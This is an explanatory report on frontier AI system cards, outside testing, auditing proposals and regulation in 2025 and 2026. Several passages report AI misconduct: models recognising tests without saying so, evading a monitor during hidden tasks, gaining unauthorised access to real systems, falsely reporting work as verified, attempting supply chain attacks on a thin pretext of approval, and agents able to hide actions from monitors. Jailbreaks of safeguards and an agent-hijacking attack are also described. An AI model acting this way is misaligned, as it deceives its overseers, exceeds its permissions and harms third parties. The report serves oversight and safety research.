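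The second example involved a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which a model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The recommendation came too late for OpenAI to follow, but a reader of its card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

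STREAM scores cover only standardised question sets and tasks, not uplift trials or open-ended probing by experts. They therefore leave out the uplift trial that contributed most to Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. A card could have better evidence than its score suggests.

### What later cards have improved

The 2026 cards address more of these criticisms. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic explains what each automated biology test measures, why it matters, and what score would count as notable. For the sequence-design task, it compares the model with 57 human participants and sets two levels, the 75th percentile of those participants and the best human score. It reports eight attempts per model and gives the limits on time, computing hardware and text. It also states which version of the model took each test and whether that version had safeguards.

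Anthropic added more detail in the Fable 5.1 card, including the scale experts use to rate the model's help. On this scale, 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and 4 means it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Readers can now see how much the experts disagree. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

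OpenAI has improved on a different point by publishing indicative scores for the four biology tests in the appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card. Reed and colleagues had urged it to publish such scores, which it already used internally.

Anthropic's levels of "notable" performance identify impressive scores, but they don't show how several such scores would combine to put the model over a threshold. The Fable 5 card's biology section also doesn't include a sample question with an answer. Developers now document comparisons between models and people better than they did in 2025, but they still rely on their own judgement for much of the inference about real harm.

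### The threshold for novel biological weapons

One such judgement in the Fable 5 card concerns Anthropic's second biological threshold, which a model meets if it could replace a world-leading specialist in a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 fell short, despite strong evidence to the contrary that a defensive exercise had produced.

In the exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. All six pairs used the model, and each had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on closely related questions, and the other three were general microbiologists.

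Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold. Experts who probed the model for dangerous uses called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

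Anthropic weighed two weaknesses against this evidence. First, the model rarely produced original ideas. It combined and extended published work well, but when it went beyond that work, people needed their own expertise to separate its promising ideas from speculation. Second, its strategic judgement was poor. It tended to accept the user's framing, produced over-optimistic plans, and sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic considered both weaknesses disqualifying because a team that hires a world-leading specialist is paying largely for ideas and judgement.

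It had two more general reasons for caution about the impressive results. AI systems tend to do worse in practical work than on well-defined tests, and getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes skill in the science and in using language models.

The exercise is weaker evidence than the headline result suggests. If luck alone had determined the ranking, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. Anthropic wrote that the model seemed to have "nullified" the difference in specialist knowledge, which assumes that specialists would have done better without the model. No team worked without it, so the exercise can't show how large their advantage would have been, if any. The teams also only had to write a plan, while the threshold includes making a weapon work.

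The reasons on the other side have problems too. The need for skill in using language models offers little reassurance about the well-resourced teams the threshold describes, because they could hire someone with that skill, as Anthropic did for the exercise. Anthropic also expected that better prompting and software around the model could probably fix some of its faults, such as inventing citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions, and a determined team could make the same improvements.

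The findings about originality and judgement are more persuasive because they recurred in several exercises with different participants. In one, five teams of three developed dangerous scenarios with the model's help, and scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but the card describes no comparison group working without the model, although it does for the chemistry trial. The exercise therefore can't show how much the model improved the plans.

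Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. It lists this among the limitations that support its conclusion, but the designs might either fail in ways the reviewers did not foresee or work better than the reviewers expected.

The published evidence makes Anthropic's conclusion reasonable but doesn't establish it. Anthropic wrote that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". It did not say how many areas would be enough to cross the threshold, or whether a third winning generalist team would have changed its conclusion.

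The conclusion is also narrow because the threshold concerns replacing scarce experts. A model could make existing experts much more dangerous without meeting it. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and materially improve their chances. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi considered replacement a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic was considering only that one.

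Anthropic added broad biology filters to the public version anyway, rather than relying on the threshold alone. The filters made a mistaken judgement less dangerous, because most users could not reach the capabilities in question, but they would not help if somebody stole the weights. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered biological capabilities. It kept its existing security controls and said it did not believe such attackers were making this a priority. It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

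For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported a similar exercise with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones, and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Both exercises suggest that generalists using the model can come close to specialists on such tasks. The order changed between the two exercises, which shows that a ranking of only five or six teams is unreliable.

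### When tests stop being informative

Anthropic has had even more difficulty with its tests of automated AI research. It originally used a set of programming and research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, reasoning that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up AI development. By June, the model beat the top human level on all but one of them. Anthropic acknowledged that the tests no longer showed that the model was below the threshold, and by September it had stopped running them on new models.

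The developer now relies mainly on its staff's experience, and concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. To support this, it examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for serious mistakes. In 41 cases the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In one of these, it told a user that it had verified a reporting tool "end-to-end", but the tool failed when the user ran it immediately afterwards.

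These examples are informative, and a company has little commercial reason to publish them. But Anthropic gives no comparable count of its human engineers' mistakes. It also looked specifically for failures, so the examples show that the model has weaknesses but not how much of the researchers' work it could do despite them.

Anthropic also combines many benchmark results into a single index to check whether AI progress is speeding up. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic concluded that there had been no further acceleration. The uncertainty ranges, 157.3 to 165.4 and 156.2 to 162.8, mostly overlapped. In September, Anthropic recalculated the index with updated data and put Mythos 5 at 159.5. That 1.8-point revision is nearly as large as the original 2.4-point gap between the models, so the index is a weak guide to changes in pace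 over a few months. Anthropic has other internal measures of acceleration but keeps many of them confidential, so outsiders cannot check those.

A newer test called CoBench gives readers more evidence. It gives a model Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from some point in the past and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. In August, according to thezvi, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2. Outsiders can use the 85% threshold to treat lower scores as evidence against full replacement, but not to judge when a model would start to accelerate research dangerously.

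Published scores can also be wrong for mundane reasons. While evaluating Mythos 5, Anthropic discovered that one of its AI research tests had been running on different types of processor, which affected the scores. The test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. When Anthropic repeated it on fixed hardware, Mythos Preview's average speedup rose from 42 times to 61 times. The correction did not change the safety conclusion, because both figures were far above the level Anthropic had set. But readers of the earlier card could not have known that the published figure was nearly a third too low.

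A developer may also set aside an alarming test result. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range for one of its thresholds on harmful manipulation. It classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. These are good reasons to distrust the score, but they would apply equally to a low score, so a developer that discounts a high score for these reasons cannot treat a low score on the same test as reassuring.

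Anthropic also plans to drop one of its automated biology tests because the automatic grading may reject valid solutions and accept designs that would not work. It now describes these tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging its most capable models, and supplements them with assessments by experts. In September, however, those assessments used a version of the model that probably had more pronounced weaknesses than the final one, which could make the released model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic said the difference modestly reduced its confidence.

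### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests are also limited because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and did not always mention this in its written reasoning. Technical errors had also exposed that reasoning to the grading process in a small fraction of training, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions there.

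Anthropic judged that the model's recognition of tests had probably not seriously undermined the safety conclusions. Anthropic had watched for bad behaviour while staff used the model normally, run some tests, using real company code, that the model found hard to distinguish from normal work, and altered the model's internal processing to make tests seem more realistic to it. Together these methods provide better evidence than artificial tests alone. Anthropic still expected test recognition to matter more in later assessments.

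thezvi was less reassured, and argued that test recognition matters most if a model really is dangerous. A well-behaved model acts in much the same way whether or not it recognises a test, while a model with harmful aims would have a reason to behave well only when it thought someone was testing it. Good test results are therefore least reassuring about the models that would do the most harm. Observing ordinary use helps with this problem, but only if the developer's monitoring would catch a model that was trying to hide something.

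In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports testing whether models could complete a hidden task without a monitoring system noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in up to 22% of attempts, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 also faced a stronger monitor, and its success rate was 13.9% when it could reason before acting. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at evading current oversight than Mythos Preview was at evading the oversight of its time. That is a fair reading of mixed results, but it depends on monitors improving as fast as models.

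### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models since *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models then in use. The rating covers catastrophic harm that a model's own misaligned actions make substantially more likely. It barely changed over the next ten months, even as the models became much more capable.

| Date | Models assessed | Anthropic's rating |
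|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | All models, as of mid-July | Low |
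| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The summary of the Fable 5 card described the risk as "low" for 16 days, although the chapter it summarised rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June and raised the rating itself to "low" in August.

It did so because of incidents during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, first disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The models in all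 these tests were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

These incidents do not prove that the earlier rating was wrong. None was a catastrophe, and in the three cases that Anthropic disclosed, the model had been misinformed about its situation. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, and that it moved to "low" because it was less certain. The cases with the configuration error still show a danger in telling models that they are being tested, because a model that believes its actions have no real consequences may be less careful, and that belief may be false.

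The greater problem for the earlier cards is that Anthropic took so long to notice. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic discovered this only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Part of Anthropic's case for low risk is that it would notice seriously misaligned behaviour. The delay shows that Anthropic could miss serious incidents in its own safety testing, a possibility the earlier conclusions had not allowed enough for. It doesn't show that Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of the models equally poorly, because the failure occurred in an outside company's test environment.

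Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview in April. It did not consider them significant safety risks for Mythos Preview, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Two months later, it released a somewhat more capable model with essentially the same rating.

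A second disclosure in August concerned biological and chemical weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that report on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic revealed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic's system cards cite these classifiers as a reason for considering the risk from known weapons low. If the blog is right, for most of a year at least part of that protection was weaker than Anthropic believed.

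Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures and for raising the rating even though it thought its arguments might justify leaving it unchanged. thezvi, who had initially doubted the value of risk reports, credited the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, and agreed that the uncertainty alone justified a rating of "low".

The episode also shows that outsiders can learn little from the rating. Anthropic did not attach a probability to "very low" or "low" in either the June or the September card, so nobody can calculate how much the assessed risk rose. Anthropic left the rating unchanged in the June card, which had 119 pages on alignment, and later raised it because of a set of accidents. The higher rating did not prevent the next release. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it was still analysing the incidents in depth, and it published the Fable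 5.1 card the next day.

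## Who outside the company uses the documents, and can outsiders affect a release?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, is one of the most thorough public readers of system cards. He goes through the large developers' cards chapter by chapter, compares the results with those for earlier models, and points out reasoning he finds weak.

He can also check one company's card against another's. In his review of the GPT-5.5 card, he noticed that the model scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test of resistance to prompt injection, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4. He thought 99.8% was too high for a realistic test. OpenAI hadn't described exactly what it measured, so he turned to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which had a separate score for GPT-5.4. He also noticed that OpenAI reported large gains for GPT-5.5-Pro, a version that uses far more computing power, but gave no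 figures for GPT-5.4-Pro, so readers couldn't tell how much of the gain was new.

Mowshowitz called that card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, but he finds Anthropic's hard to get through. In his review of the Fable 5 card, which he put at 319 pages, he wrote that at some point a reader has to accept the length and skip. He skimmed the parts that had changed little since the previous three cards. Someone who has read those cards can do this, but a newcomer can't tell which parts are new. He found it helpful that Anthropic had written the section on alignment risk largely as a list of changes since Mythos Preview.

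Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on the day it released the model, so customers were already using Fable 5 before anyone outside the company could have finished reading the card. The card has many charts and tables, so 300 words a page is a reasonable guess. By his count of 319 pages, that makes 95,700 words, which would take roughly six hours and 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At 200 words a page it would take a little over four hours, and at 400 about eight and a half. Checking the tables or looking up an earlier card would add to this.

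Readers got Anthropic to change one safeguard. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that, in a narrow set of cases, it would alter requests for help building frontier models or steer the model's answers, without telling the user. By Mowshowitz's account, this would have affected about 0.03% of queries. Many users were furious, and Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. An older model, Opus 4.8, now answers such requests, and users can see when it does.

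The users could object because Anthropic had published the detail, which a two-page summary might well have left out. But the change came after the release, and it made a restriction visible without removing it. It may also have broadened the restriction. Mowshowitz pointed out that a visible filter lets attackers see which requests trigger it, so the developer has to block more to compensate.

### Summaries and indices

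Campsie and colleagues counted the words in 22 cards while trying to fit the most useful information about each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They found the numbers hard to compare because two developers may report the same benchmark but use different versions of it, give the model different tools or let it reason for longer. Some of the most important claims, such as OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was its most aligned model, don't reduce to a single score. A small card can help readers spot a difference between models, but it has no room for the test conditions they need to judge whether the difference is real.

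The Future of Life Institute assesses companies in its AI Safety Index, using their system cards and a questionnaire among its evidence. The questionnaire can add to what the cards disclose. In its answers, published in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the organisations that had tested its models and said that outside testers of o3 had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. This helps show when testers had access, although it is OpenAI's own account.

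Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure. For each item on a list, the researchers record what the developer disclosed and where, and give it a score. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* begins with the methods OpenAI used to acquire training data. It cites a sentence from the o3 and o4-mini system card that names public information, data from partners, and material from users and trainers, and it scores the item 0. OpenAI could improve that score by writing a more specific sentence, without changing how it tests or releases a model.

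It is unclear whether any developer has changed a release because of these projects. An index covers many companies at once and usually appears long after the models it assesses are released, so it is more likely to influence what a developer puts in its next card than to change a release.

### Customers and governments

For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies about how people write and use reports on AI tests. Interviewees said that such reports mainly address technical readers. Policymakers have little time and limited technical knowledge, and often read the reports only at a high level. Staufer and colleagues concluded that model testers use the reports more than policymakers do. This conclusion rests on only ten interviews, mostly with testing specialists, but it is plausible given the length and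 vocabulary of the documents.

Business customers are harder to study, because companies rarely publish their reasons for choosing a model. A purchasing rule that required a system card, or a contract that referred to a result in one, would be better evidence that customers use these documents than a customer's statement that it cares about safety. A hospital or a town council may have nobody who can judge whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, even if somebody there reads the whole card. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shared independent assessment would spare companies and agencies from trying to evaluate advanced models themselves, and that governments should require audits when buying AI.

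### Published error rates for a child-safety tool

A card is easier to use when the model has one well-defined task. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Online platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but they need a classifier to find images nobody has identified yet. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms had relied on a handful of such tools whose makers published little about how well they worked. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, is a co-author.

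OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and published its error rates by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

A platform can use these figures to decide which images to flag and which to send to a human reviewer. The classifier gives each image a score, and the platform flags images that reach a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent photographs, and the figures cover both kinds of error. The published gap between groups also gives OpenAI a specific fault to correct, and Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that transparency has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition.

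Publishing the gap exposes OpenAI to criticism that its competitors avoid. Outsiders can't tell whether those competitors' classifiers are better or worse. A card for a general-purpose model can rarely be this useful, because nobody can count how often the model fails to prevent a hypothetical biological attack. But developers can publish error rates for the classifiers that guard such models, and customers could use those in much the same way.

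### What outside testers receive

External testers can influence a release more directly than readers can, because some of them see the model before its release. They include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and non-profits such as METR.

Brundage and colleagues reviewed third-party testing as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Even those with early access could usually only send the model requests and read its answers, although some government testers had also seen a model's written reasoning and internal documents. Developers set the terms in mostly confidential contracts with each tester. Testers depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, which gave them a reason to avoid offending the companies.

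Developers also choose which version of the model to share with outside testers, and when. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined how well the model could work autonomously for long periods, plan laboratory work and hack, and how prone it was to deceive. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested the final version shortly before its public release.

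If testers get an early version, the developer has time to act on what they find, but the released model may behave differently. If they get the final version, the results apply to the product, but a serious finding would mean postponing a launch that is days away. Apollo Research adds that even a perfect test of the final version comes too late for some risks, because staff may have used the model internally for months. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, long before any final test.

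Some of the testing of Fable 5's safeguards was also done on a different model. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, a security company, participants attacked similar classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4.8. A private round with 2,000 submissions targeted Fable 5 itself. Neither produced a universal jailbreak. AISI had more success, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the results. Its experts needed a few hours to get Mythos 5 to answer a single request for help with an attack, and two days to get such help in longer tasks where the model works on its own. Earlier models' safeguards had failed completely within hours, so this was an improvement, but two days is not long for a determined attacker.

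### Whether findings arrive in time

AISI's testing of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a clear example of testers affecting a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it then addressed the problem, and that its own outside testers confirmed the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But AISI couldn't properly test that final configuration.

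AISI found the fault early enough for OpenAI to change the safeguards, but could not confirm that the change worked. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the model was safe to release, and argued that no developer should make that decision alone. A second test by AISI would have been much better evidence than that assurance, though the change may have worked, and OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts.

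Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model before its public release. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September 2026, and AISI published its results on 28 September. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI had already described independent tests of this kind in the system card published at launch. So OpenAI knew by launch day at the latest that the model attempted supply chain attacks, and anyone who read the card could learn this too.

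OpenAI left the independent findings out of its launch announcement, as Socket pointed out. It was more candid in the system card, which helps readers but isn't evidence that AISI changed the release. OpenAI restricted hacking and added monitoring, but it had other reasons for both, and it hasn't published a version of its plan from before AISI's findings.

According to AISI's later account, Astra often asked for permission before attacking the simulated software suppliers, while the two earlier models never asked. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This could mean that Astra checks with its user more often or that it is good at finding excuses, which affects how worrying the results are, and the overall success rate of 29.2% doesn't show which reading is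 right.

Two months later, on 1 December, AISI again published after a release. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had built without planting a route for attackers. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

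By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter safeguards. AISI had switched the safeguards off to measure the underlying ability. No human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use the released model this way.

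The British government used these findings without waiting for anyone to interpret a system card. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and TRT Haber reports that officials had shared the results with the prime minister before he spoke publicly about keeping AI under human control. A report from the government's own testers can reach ministers faster than a long company document. The findings also influenced how people defend their networks, even though the model was already available.

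Outsiders can also change a product after its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. It initially thought that nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI presents the case as an example of testing that led to repairs. CAISI needed time to develop the attack, and a test lasting a few days might have ended before it succeeded.

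### What test reports leave out

If a tester reports finding no dangerous hacking ability in a model, readers need to know how long the tester had, whether the model's safeguards were on, and who paid for the work. Staufer and colleagues checked for such context in 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on each of nine components, such as the testers' identity, the method and the limitations.

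The average score was 0.86. Only seven of the 20 reports specified what access or resources the testers had. Three covered how the developer chose the testers, the testers' contracts or conflicts of interest, but mostly for people recruited for comparison with the model. None stated when its findings would no longer apply, for example after further training or a change to the safeguards. That information would have been especially important for GPT-5.5, because its safeguards changed after AISI tested them.

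Outside testers did not always give more context than developers. For OpenAI's o1 model, the British and American government institutes' report scored an average of about 1.2, OpenAI's own card 0.89 and METR's report 0.78. The scores measure how fully a report describes the testing, not how good the testing was, so METR may have tested the model very well but described the conditions briefly. Contracts may also require testers to keep some terms confidential.

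Some interviewees wanted reports to include the start and end dates of testing and the model version used at each stage, because developers' launch schedules often conflict with the time testers need. Developers could easily add these details to a system card, but none of the six company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined called for disclosing the access and resources testers received. The study predates the 2026 system cards, some of which describe test conditions more fully.

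### Proposals for auditing

Even with better reporting, outsiders would still depend on what a developer chose to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information, much as financial auditors examine a company's accounts. The auditors would publish their conclusions and keep sensitive details private. Unlike most current testers, they would examine the whole company, including models that only staff use and how managers make safety decisions.

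The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on company information and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice, and cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the organisation. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

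They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An audit's conclusion would also expire once its assumptions no longer held, so a developer that changed its safeguards could not keep relying on an earlier approval.

System cards leave out information about release decisions, such as when managers received a test result and whether anyone objected. An auditor with access to meeting records and staff could also report this information without revealing dangerous details.

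The main danger is that auditors come to depend on the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop major frauds, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. They propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to do the auditing, so they have practical knowledge of the problem but also a stake in how it is solved.

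Audits also take time and money, and careful developers would be at a disadvantage if only they took part. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and want wide participation. Some jurisdictions have begun to write audits into law, but the arrangements that developers announced in the autumn of 2026 were voluntary.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

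Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and it and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the developer they assess.

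Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) sets out the company's own criteria for independence. One is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer. Accenture is large enough that it could probably survive without Anthropic's money, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

In the same post, Anthropic announced a much stronger arrangement with METR that has less of this problem. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

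OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its internal AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received.

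On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce would look for gaps in the company's alignment tests (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. The table compares five arrangements whose publication terms the companies or evaluators have described.

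| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI (pilot) | Monitoring of internal agents | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto for Anthropic; narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Biological and chemical chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
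| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest in the table, because METR can tell the public when it thinks a redaction is unjustified. CNA also carries a Reuters report that both companies had initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since a detail about training may be useful both to a rival and to someone assessing risk. Letting evaluators object publicly to a redaction allows the company to keep the secret while readers learn that something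 is missing.

Access to staff is the main dispute at OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that such work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

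Apollo's six-person team also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule helps keep rumours out of a public report, but it gives OpenAI some control over evidence that often exists only in conversation, such as who objected to a release and what happened next.

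Employees may be reluctant to speak anyway. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues will be more careful about what they tell an evaluator if they believe the two employees.

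OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after it signed the four agreements, so the new assessments could not have informed that release. Apollo's assessment will last four months and covers training and internal use, where a finding could affect a model well before anyone sets a launch date. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. The terms made public so far cover what evaluators may see and publish, and the developer still decides whether to release the model.

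## What does the law require, and can it stop a release?

A law can require an AI developer to publish its safety results, to follow the safety framework it has published, or to hold back a model that is too dangerous. If a developer only has to publish, it could report that its model helps novices build a weapon and still release the model the same day. If it must also follow its own framework, it has to hold back a model only when that framework rules out the release. Only the third duty sets a limit that the developer doesn't write itself.

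California, New York and Illinois have enacted the first two duties. None has enacted the third, although New York's legislature passed it in 2025. The EU requires developers to reduce serious risks and gives the European Commission the power to have a model withdrawn. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 legally imposes none of these duties, because it is voluntary and unenforceable.

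### The European Union: a detailed report for the regulator

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. Its strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

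Under Article 53, the developer also has to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act does not require the developer to publish those results. The main document the developer must publish is a summary of the content used for training.

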